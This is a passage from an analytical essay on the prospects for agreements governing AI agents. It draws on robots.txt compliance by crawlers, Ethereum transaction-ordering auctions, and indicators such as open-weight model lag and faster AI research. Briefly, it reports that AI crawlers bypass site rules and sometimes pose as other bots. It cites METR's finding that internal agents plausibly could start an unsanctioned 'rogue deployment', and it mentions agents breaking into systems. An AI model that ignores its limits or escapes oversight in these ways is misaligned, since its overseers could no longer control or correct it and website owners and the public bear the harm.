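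Crawler operators and website owners also wanted much the same thing. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) describes the exchange behind web search, in which sites let crawlers in and get visitors in return. Suppose a site has 1,000 equally useful pages and asks crawlers to avoid 50 of them. A search engine that complies gets 950 pages. One that ignores the request gets all 1,000, or none if the owner notices and blocks it. Ignoring the request yields more pages on average only if the chance of being blocked is below 5 percent, so even a weak threat of blocking could protect a rule that required so little.

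The robots exclusion rule became a formal standard only in 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022). Koster (1996), in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, had recommended that a standards body document any future version, but according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019), developers were still interpreting the rule in different ways 25 years after its creation. The 2022 standard settles details such as which line applies when two conflict (the one that matches more of the address). It also states that the rules don't authorise or deny access, and warns that listing a private folder in the file reveals its location to everyone.

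### When the bargain broke

Companies that train language models want as much text as they can get, and they don't necessarily send visitors back. AI systems that read pages to answer a question may not either. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 15 percent of visits to Google when there was no AI summary and on 8 percent when there was one. Pew didn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and people may ask different kinds of questions when summaries appear. But those figures give publishers an obvious reason to be less welcoming.

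Many publishers responded by editing their robots.txt files. In the web collections that researchers examined, the share of text restricted for AI crawlers rose from almost zero in April 2023 to over 5 percent in April 2024. Among the most actively maintained sites, the share was more than a quarter.

These requests are harder to enforce than the old ones. If a site asks an AI crawler to avoid all of its pages, a crawler that complies gets nothing. Ignoring the request is then worthwhile no matter how likely the owner is to block the crawler, unless the company running it faces other risks, such as a lawsuit or damage to its reputation. Small and anonymous operators face less of this risk than Google or OpenAI.

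*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises earlier studies of compliance with robots.txt. One found that the major AI crawlers generally respect the file, while another found only moderate compliance, partly because some bots pretend to be others. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that 13 percent of AI bots' requests bypassed the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 percent. For the last quarter of that year, Digiday cites a TollBit figure of 30 percent, though Wired reported 13 percent. PPC Land cites a TollBit figure of about 15 percent for AI page fetchers in Europe in the first half of 2026.

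TollBit sells websites a way to charge bots, so it benefits when publishers worry about them. The conflicting figures also leave it unclear whether compliance kept getting worse after mid-2025. Even if the rate of violations had stayed constant, violations would have grown with the traffic. TollBit counted one AI visitor for every 200 visitors at the start of 2025, and one for every 31 human visits by the end of the year.

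Some of these visits break no promise, because companies have narrowed what they think the rule covers. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the language about complying with robots.txt from its description of the ChatGPT bot that fetches a page when a user asks a question. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that the bot was reaching sites that had disallowed it. OpenAI reasons that the rule for automatic crawlers may not apply because a person started the visit. Perplexity and Google take similar positions on user-requested visits, while Anthropic says all of its bots obey robots.txt.

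Koster was worried about robots run by individual users as early as 1995. He thought the greatest danger was the number of people who might run one, and noted that nobody could fix a faulty robot once its author had distributed it. He tried to persuade authors not to release such robots, and at least some cancelled their plans. Persuasion could work when a few people wrote all the robots. Today's AI agents are much more like the robots he wanted to keep from the public than like the search crawlers his rule governed.

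### Locks, bills and a new standard

Publishers who no longer trust robots.txt are turning to tools that can refuse a request. By mid-2025, TollBit had found that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots had risen 336 percent in a year. Bots also ran into its paywall about 360 percent more often in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, although that figure doesn't measure payments. Lawyers also use the file, which Technology Law's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* describes as central to several recent lawsuits and to licence negotiations.

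Most large sites still don't disallow AI crawlers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites on 25 November and found readable robots.txt files on 6,368. Of these, 16.8 percent disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, but only 6.7 percent disallowed its search crawler. Publishers are more willing to refuse a crawler that collects text for training than one that might send them readers.

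That choice is harder when one crawler collects pages for both search and training, as those of Google, Apple and Microsoft do. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes a compromise that the network company Cloudflare introduced in September. A site can now let these three crawlers in for search while asking them not to use its pages for training. Cloudflare blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. But it can't see what Google, Apple or Microsoft does with a page afterwards, so publishers have to trust the companies they depend on most for readers to honor the request.

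The IETF has been trying to write a better rule. Two drafts from its working group on AI preferences would separate permission to fetch a page from permission to use it. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) adds a line to robots.txt for this purpose. A change to that line applies only after a crawler has fetched both the file and the page again, so it doesn't affect copies that companies already have. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three uses: training a model, feeding a page to a model as it answers, and search. Its September draft states that the working group hasn't reached consensus on any of the text. The draft also leaves companies free to decide whether to follow a site's preferences.

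Koster noticed in 1996 that people were already confusing instructions not to visit a page with instructions not to list it in a search index. Separating the two would have been little burden on search companies at the time. The standard published in 2022 still dealt only with fetching, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. Few publishers in 2022 were asking for a way to opt out of AI training, so the missed opportunity is easier to see now than it was then.

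Four of the largest AI developers have agreed on a narrower rule, which lets a website refuse AI training by all the participating companies in one place. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed it in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, with Anthropic's support, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed it on 30 October 2026. The proposal creates a crawler name that stands for AI training in general and needs no new kind of instruction. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google and Bing back one robots.txt rule*, Microsoft will start to honour the signal in February 2027 and Google aims to support it early that year. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, found that none of those three companies honoured it at the start of November.

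The deal covers training on a page but not using it to answer a question, which is how publishers stand to lose readers. The companies may also be giving up little. At the IETF-related workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan describe, one AI vendor wasn't much concerned about opt-outs because there was plenty of other text to train on. Cooper (2026) cautions in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the announcements left out important context, including the IETF's effort, which began nearly two years earlier.

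In 1994 the crawler authors reached a consensus about four months after a public proposal. The workshop on AI and robots.txt took place in September 2024, and two years later the working group still hadn't agreed on definitions. This is some of the best real-world evidence that agreement gets harder as software agents multiply and more parties have a stake in their behavior. But the parties in 1994 were also giving up much less, so the number of parties can't be the whole explanation. The quick agreement among four developers in 2026 also suggests that how much each party must concede matters, since they picked an issue on which each was able to compromise.

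### Paying to go first

Ethereum is a digital ledger that many computers maintain together. People use it to trade digital coins, often through programs that set prices automatically. New transactions wait in public view until one of the computers gathers some of them into a block and adds it to the ledger. Whoever assembles the block chooses the order of its transactions, and that order can be worth a lot of money.

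Suppose an automatic exchange holds 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 100,000 units of another coin, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays at 10 million. Ignoring fees, a customer who pays in 10 ether raises the exchange's ether to 110, so its holding of the other coin must fall to 10,000,000/110, or about 90,909. The customer receives the difference, about 9,091 coins.

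A bot sees this order waiting and places its own 10-ether purchase ahead of it. The bot gets the 9,091 coins the customer would have received, and the customer, now paying a higher price, gets only 7,576, or 17 percent fewer. The bot then sells its coins back to the exchange for 11.8 ether, making a profit of 1.8 ether in a single block. It can do this without better information about the coin's value because its purchase goes through before the customer's.

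Many bots can spot the same opportunity, but only one can go first. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Philip Daian and colleagues, documented how bots repeatedly raised the fees they offered for an early place in the block to outbid one another. The paper called these contests priority gas auctions, after gas, Ethereum's unit for measuring the computing work that a transaction requires.

The contests were a collective action problem. If one bot bids 1.7 ether to win an opportunity worth 1.8, and the losing bot pays 0.1 for its failed transaction, the two together earn nothing. Failed transactions also took up space that other users needed. Daian and colleagues warned that if the profits from ordering transactions grew large enough, the people who assembled blocks might try to rewrite recent history to capture them, which would endanger Ethereum itself.

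### An auction that paid the people who ran it

In early 2021 the research organisation Flashbots offered a different kind of auction, in which bots could send sealed bids privately to miners, who assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time. Losing bidders paid nothing, and their transactions never reached the ledger. Miners could earn more by installing the software, and within months those with most of Ethereum's mining power were using it.

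Ethereum replaced its miners with validators in 2022, and Flashbots' next tool, MEV-Boost, divided the work further. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing and ordering transactions. Bots look for these opportunities and send them to specialised companies called builders, which assemble complete blocks. Builders submit bids through intermediaries called relays, and the validator whose turn it is picks the block that pays most. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) traces the idea of separating these jobs to Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, who worried that a few operators would otherwise come to control validation. With the jobs separated, a small validator with no trading skill can sell its turn for as much as a large one.

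The tool moved much of the bidding off the public ledger and greatly reduced the waste from failed bids. It also spread the money among validators. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on these profits, cites a finding that validators keep about 90 percent of them and builders get the rest. But the customer in the example still gets 17 percent fewer coins. The auction resolved the conflict between the bots but didn't protect the people they were profiting from, who had no part in the auction.

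It also moved the concentration that Buterin feared from validators to builders. *SoK* cites one study in which three builders produced about 80 percent of blocks between October 2023 and March 2024, and another in which two produced over 85 percent. Private deals partly explain this. *Boost+* (2026) describes how the builder Titan receives orders from Banana Gun, a popular trading bot. Those orders let Titan assemble more valuable blocks and win more auctions, and a builder that wins often is more attractive to other traders. Its lead reinforces itself, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

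Dominant builders could charge more or leave out transactions they dislike. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) studies a proposal to write the separation of builders and validators into Ethereum's rules. This change would make validators less dependent on relays, but builders with the best private orders would keep their advantage.

### What AI agents have in common with these bots

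Ethereum's late remedy worked because it didn't require the bots to agree. Every bot had to get its transactions into the same ledger, and whoever assembled the next block could decide how to sell the places in it. The first miner to install Flashbots' software could profit without waiting for the rest. By contrast, a company that slows its AI development alone puts itself at a disadvantage and gains only if its rivals follow.

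Some markets for AI agents could be fixed in the same way. A restaurant booking site controls who gets a table through it, just as a miner controlled places in a block. Suppose the site charges a $10 deposit per table and keeps it if nobody turns up. An agent that books five tables to use one costs its owner $40, and the site earns money from enforcing the rule. The site wouldn't need to identify the company that made the agent or check whether that company had signed an agreement.

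This works only where agents have to pass through something that somebody can control for profit. No one sells places in line for releasing a new AI model, so the same method can't stop developers from cutting safety tests. Agents that roam the open web can also move from one site to another or pass themselves off as human visitors. They are more like crawlers, which visit millions of sites that no single owner controls.

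Search engines had a reason to obey robots.txt because the sites that excluded them from a few pages welcomed them to the rest, and they could lose that access. A rule for AI agents would have similar support if shops, banks and booking sites gave agents that followed it access that they refused to others. These businesses would need to recognise an agent reliably, but the workshop on AI and robots.txt left identifying crawlers and auditing their behaviour out of the first round of standards work. Participants had named the lack of any way to monitor compliance as a leading cause of distrust.

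Letting platforms enforce the rules would also give them power. Two builders produced 85 percent of Ethereum's blocks. If two booking sites handled the same share of restaurant tables, they could stop phantom bookings almost at once, but they could also favour their own agents. Diners would have as little say as the customer whose order the bot jumped ahead of.

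## What signs would show that the chance is passing?

A chance to agree can pass in two ways: agreement can become less likely in any given year, or time can run short. Suppose the parties have a 10 percent chance of reaching a good agreement in any one year, and ten years in which it would still help. Their overall chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If the yearly chance falls to 5 percent, the overall chance falls to 40 percent. If the yearly chance stays at 10 percent but only two years remain, the overall chance is 19 percent.

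People speak of a closing window both when time is running out and when agreement is getting harder, but the two problems have different remedies. Slowing AI development gives people more time. Making a hard agreement easier requires other changes, such as fewer parties, terms that are easier to meet or better checks.

Each sign in the table follows from a mechanism that makes agreement harder or leaves less time for it. The last column gives rough judgements about what would count against the view that the chance is passing.

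| Sign | What to measure | Harder or more urgent? | Reading that would count against a closing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers near the frontier | Companies within five points of the top score, and the lag of open-weight models | Harder | Two or three companies, and a lag of more than a year |
| Dealings between agents | Share of online activity, and contacts between agents with different owners | Harder | A flat share, with people still approving most deals |
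| Accountability | Time needed to trace an agent to someone who can stop or change it | Harder | Hours, even for agents built on open-weight models |
| Automated research | Pace of AI progress compared with earlier years | Mostly more urgent | A year back at the old pace |
| Dependence | Spending that companies can't cancel, and political money for and against binding rules | Harder | Companies that could absorb a slowdown, and more money for rules than against them |
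| Promises | What a company does when a rival moves ahead | Harder | A costly promise kept by a company that has lost its lead |

### Developers near the frontier

If more companies can build the best agents, more companies have to sign any agreement about what agents may do. Four companies have models within five points of the top score on the Intelligence Index, which is run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the new model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53.

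The second rank has more developers. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counted four substantive providers of closed models in its review of 2025 and found far more companies publishing open-weight ones. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta were among the developers Moonshot's model overtook.

Open-weight models matter here because anyone with the hardware can change an agent built on one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. So if the leading closed developers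 agreed on how agents with some new ability must behave, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability about three months later and ignore the rule.

The lag grows daily until the next open-weight release, so the lag at release is a fairer comparison. Raschka counts 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo, with no steady trend. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up slightly from its earlier estimate of three.

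The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader in October. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though changes to the index may explain part of the increase.

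Extrapolating such a series is risky. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin predicted the date in the title from how long open-weight models had taken to catch up. Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on that date. So far, open-weight models look like a persistent obstacle to agreement, but there is little evidence that the obstacle is growing.

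### Agents among agents

There seems to be no public count of running AI agents. The available substitute measures have all risen, including AI visits to websites during 2025 and tool calls through OpenAI during 2026. But they track how agents deal with websites and software, not how often agents deal with each other, which is when people are least likely to notice a broken rule.

Anthropic wrote in August that true multi-agent systems were "still in their infancy". It expects contact between agents to increase soon, and thinks this could plausibly exceed all contact involving people before anyone understands how to make contact between agents go well.

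One of its experiments suggests how much owners gain by letting agents work together. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws while writing 27 million tokens, while agents that worked separately found 21 with 6.5 million. In the parts of the code that both searched, the two groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The agents with the forum found about three times as many flaws per token overall, but roughly half of their finds were in parts that the separate agents hadn't been told to search. A clear advantage for working together would give companies a reason to connect their agents much faster.

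In another experiment, agents had to send jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They began checking the queue up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. It would be useful for shared services to publish the percentage of requests they accept, since it would fall as agents crowded one another out.

A count of agents can overstate the number of parties to an agreement. The 45 agents all worked for Anthropic, which could have stopped or changed them at will, so they were effectively one party. Dealings between agents with different owners are a better measure, but data on them is harder to get.

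### Can anyone still stop them?

Agreements about agents only work if somebody can make the agents comply. This should be easiest for a developer that runs agents on its own computers. But after testing the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded in the spring of 2026 that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines this as a set of agents running on their own without people knowing.

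Outside the companies, a rough sign is how long the responsible authority takes to hear of an incident. In the Australian Medicare case, it took about three months. That is only one case, and the delay reflects disclosure more than detection, but a rule that relies on prompt punishment would work poorly with delays that long.

Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and the model is good enough for that to matter. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that it ranked 13th among all models, and first among open-weight ones, in a comparison based on more than 17,500 real sessions in which agents worked for users.

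But the same article gives some reason for comfort. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed, so an ordinary home computer can't run it. Most people who want to run an altered copy would have to rent computing power, and the companies that rent it out could be asked to know their customers. If a model this capable fitted on a laptop, people could run it without going through those companies. The memory needed to run a model of a given ability may therefore be a better sign that the chance is passing than the open-weight lag.

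### How fast research is going

The speed of AI research is one sign to watch. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which had unusually deep access to the company, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

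In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turn this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale gives a close figure, 2⁰·⁸, or about 1.74. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would then rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

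The simpler methods give fairly similar dates. Extrapolating recent progress in research judgement gives July or September 2027, extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. These aren't independent checks, because most of them rely on data from the same company.

The forecasts have also moved a lot. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even their most aggressive model then put the chance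 of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4 percent, but three months later they concluded that the speed-up had happened.

If a single report can move the forecast this far, the forecast could also move back. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the index behind METR's estimate shows progress at 1.9 times the old rate for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times when METR includes every developer's models. Replacing 2 with 1.4 and keeping the 80 percent share would put AI's contribution at a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

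Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mostly about whether AI systems could keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo expects them to, and Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence.

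Others fall in between. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张 reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based work in perhaps three to four years. Schulman and two other researchers found it quite credible that AI researchers' productivity would rise tenfold within two years, but they saw a remaining weakness in deciding which goals to pursue.

This sign mostly shows how much time is left. If Kokotajlo is right, negotiators have a year or two, and if Erdil is right they may have more than a decade, but neither date makes a given treaty harder to sign. Fast research can make agreement harder, though, through the commitment problem. In the earlier example from Powell's model, a deal failed when the weaker side's chance of winning rose by 30 percentage points between negotiations. A rise of 15 points would leave a deal possible, but at twice the pace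 the rise over the same period would be 30 points.

Rapid progress can also make coordination harder if a model is stolen. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If China stole a model in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

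Faster research could also let the best closed models pull well ahead of open-weight models even if the lag in days stayed the same. If the frontier moves twice as fast as it used to, a 93-day lag represents about as much progress as a six-month lag did before. Fewer parties would then be at the front, which would count a little against the closing-window view, though those behind would still reach every dangerous ability eventually.

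### Money and promises

Once a company has signed long contracts for computing power, slowing down costs it more. If a company takes in $12 billion a year and owes suppliers $10 billion of it, a slowdown that cut its income by a quarter would leave it $1 billion short. If it owed $5 billion, it would have $4 billion left. The ratio of fixed commitments to income is therefore more informative than the size of either, and it tends to rise while companies are building for expected growth. The largest cloud companies plan to invest over half a trillion dollars in 2026, which suggests that this ratio matters but doesn't show which companies would be unable to pay.

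AI companies also depend on their own models. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produce most of the code at the major AI companies. A rule that restricted those models would slow down the people who had to implement it.

Political spending is harder to interpret. In the same essay, Amodei promises "substantial financial backing" for two Anthropic proposals, one of which would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones. A rising total could therefore mean that the industry was spending more to oppose rules, or that part of it was spending more to support them. Only a breakdown by purpose would help, and even then a company might support a rule in general while lobbying against a clause that would hurt its business.

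Promises are easier to follow because companies make them in public. The leading companies have already made some of their promises to stop conditional on what their rivals do. A less obvious problem is that a company that decides for itself when it has reached a threshold can pass it while sincerely believing that it has kept its word. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

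Releases haven't slowed either. DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took turns launching stronger models in September and October while publicly asking for brakes on frontier AI. They broke no promise, since they had endorsed a slower pace for everyone, but the launches show that a company can endorse a general slowdown without slowing its own releases until every other company is bound to do the same.

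The METR assessment can be read as a sign that the chance is passing or that it is still open. Anthropic let outside evaluators work at the company for eleven weeks and publish conclusions it might not have chosen, which few companies in any industry would do. METR could also tell readers that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition was already limiting what one party could show the others, as one would expect from Fearon's account of private information.

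Several other events of 2026 count against the view that agreement is getting harder. Six companies signed the White House Accord, the United States and China set up a channel for AI incidents, and four developers agreed on a common way for websites to refuse AI training. The parties gave up little in each case. The 31 December deadline for the six companies to hire outside auditors will be a better test. An even better test would be an auditor's finding that delayed one company's release while a rival went ahead.

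### Earlier warnings

People have warned before that a chance to reach agreement was passing. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". The Baruch Plan to keep nuclear weapons out of national hands failed and the chance never came back, so he was right about the agreement he wanted. But the superpowers later agreed on narrower limits. In 1963, for example, they banned most nuclear tests, after both had built large arsenals and been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis.

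Developers didn't heed the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months. But the heads of several leading developers backed a slower pace in 2026, so the missed pause evidently didn't end the chance of agreeing on one. Nobody can say whether it made the eventual terms worse, because nobody knows what a pause in 2023 would have achieved.

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, is the clearest example because it set a deadline. It argued that governments should act within eighteen months because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". By April 2026, when the eighteen months ended, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that Amodei describes as transparency legislation. Congress had passed nothing comparable to the testing regime that Anthropic now wants.

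Within three months of the deadline, agents were breaking into real systems. The chance to act before the first serious incidents had passed roughly on schedule, but the chance to get governments to act at all seems to have grown. Amodei wrote in 2026 that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable in the preceding months, and that many policymakers had become more open to action. Amodei also admits that stronger laws would have been hard to write in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, and might have imposed pointless requirements that missed the real dangers.

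Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. This dilemma weakens any list of signs, because the signs will be clearest when many agents are already running and companies already depend on them, which is too late on the closing-window view. The signs also overlap. Better models lead to more agents, more spending and faster research, so several signs worsening together may be little more than a single piece of evidence that AI has improved.

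In hindsight, supporters of the closing-window view can say that the window was still open if the parties reached an agreement in 2028, and that it had closed if they didn't. To make their view testable, supporters would have to commit to predictions beforehand. For example, they might predict that by the end of 2027 at least six companies will be within five points of the best model, that a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro will run on a single office computer, and that no leading developer will have delayed a release for safety while a rival went ahead. If all three predictions failed and the parties still hadn't agreed, the cause would probably be something other than the spread of agents.

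## Will AI tools make later agreement easier?

One good argument for waiting is that many deals fail because bargaining is difficult, and AI could make it much easier. In the earlier example of two states racing to build better agents, winning was worth 100 and a rule restraining both was worth 60 to each, so a state with a 90 percent chance of winning refused the rule. But together the two states would get 120 from the rule and only 100 from the race. If the weaker state paid the leader 40 to sign, the leader would have 100 and the weaker state 20, instead of the 90 and 10 they could expect from racing.

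The states could easily fail to reach this deal. They might never think of it, or they might disagree about who is ahead. If each thought it had a 70 percent chance of winning, their expected gains from the race would add up to 140, and no payment could satisfy both. Even if they agreed on terms, they might not trust each other to pay or to keep the rule.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) argues on economic grounds that such difficulties will shrink. It builds on Ronald Coase's 1937 insight that the costs of using markets shape how people organise. These costs come from learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies, all of which AI agents might do very cheaply. Agents also don't get impatient, so one could start bargaining over a summer rental 18 months ahead while carrying on many other negotiations.

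But easier bargaining doesn't always help everyone. If agents make job applications almost effortless, employers may receive so many that they choose worse candidates. Sellers may also respond to shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Their argument is also about markets, where courts can enforce contracts. States and rival developers often have no such court, so they would need tools that help them trust each other as well as bargain.

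| Obstacle | Tool | What the parties would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Too many possible terms to work through | AI delegates and a neutral mediator | That the delegates serve their owners and the mediator keeps secrets |
| Private information | A confidential AI auditor, or checks on computer hardware | That the inspection covers everything and reveals only what they agreed |
| Promises that a party will want to break | Money held in escrow | Whoever holds the money and judges breaches |
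| Promises that a party will want to break | Jointly built enforcement machines, or agents that can read each other's code | That nobody has hidden anything in the design |

### Finding a deal

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes how automated negotiation might work. Each party explains what it wants to its own AI delegate, which reads the background documents and asks about anything unclear. The delegates then talk to a mediator run by a trusted third party. The mediator can hear each side's private information without passing it on, and it searches for deals that every party would like. A delegate checks with its owner when something important comes up that it can't judge alone. The delegate then brings back a proposal and explains what it would take to get more.

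Suppose two AI companies are negotiating how long to wait before using a new model to develop the next one. One would accept any wait up to 60 days, and the other wants at least 40. Neither wants to reveal its limit to its rival, but both tell the mediator, which proposes 50 days.

If the companies know that the mediator splits the difference, though, each has a reason to lie. The company that would accept 60 days can claim that its limit is 50, and it gets a wait of 45 days if the other company is honest. But if the other company also exaggerates and demands at least 55, the mediator finds no overlap and the talks fail. Forethought acknowledges that mathematical results rule out a mediator that always removes this reason to lie without giving up many good deals. It hopes for one where lying rarely helps, or where the parties can't easily tell when it would.

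The best-tested AI mediator so far is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. It looks for a statement that people with different opinions can all endorse. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Group members first write down their views on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows people the winner. They criticise it, the system writes revised versions, and they vote on those.

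The trials took place in 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards. The machine worked in seconds rather than the minutes people needed. After processing the criticisms, it gave minority views somewhat more than their proportional weight.

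A preference of 56 percent is modest, and people give up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas the parties to a treaty have to give something up. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also cites the objection that a system built to produce consensus may work against real deliberation. Treaty drafters need a text that everyone will sign, but they can get one by choosing words vague enough to hide the disagreement, as Trump and Xi did with "minimum guardrails".

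People's time is another limit. The United States took 20 years to revise its rules for allocating donated kidneys, a process Tessler and colleagues otherwise admire for its wide public consultation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people must still read the drafts, write replies and come back for the next round. It therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

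### Letting an agent haggle

In December 2025 Anthropic tested such representatives in a market for its employees' unwanted belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them with a budget of $100 each. Nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, but people rated the deals as fair on average.

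Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which about half the agents used a smaller, weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. People with weaker agents didn't notice the disadvantage and rated their deals as just as fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

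*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites other early evidence that weaker agents lose predictably to stronger ones. Proposed remedies include giving everyone access to a decent basic agent and certifying agents so that they negotiate only with others of similar ability. These might work for people selling furniture, but two rival states would have to reveal how good their best models are before anyone could certify them as equal. A state that suspected it had the weaker agent might also refuse to negotiate through agents.

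Delegates don't always gain at other people's expense. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Players valued the chips differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. In one game players could consult an AI adviser, in another an AI coach commented on their proposals, and in a third they could let an AI delegate act for them. The same model powered all three.

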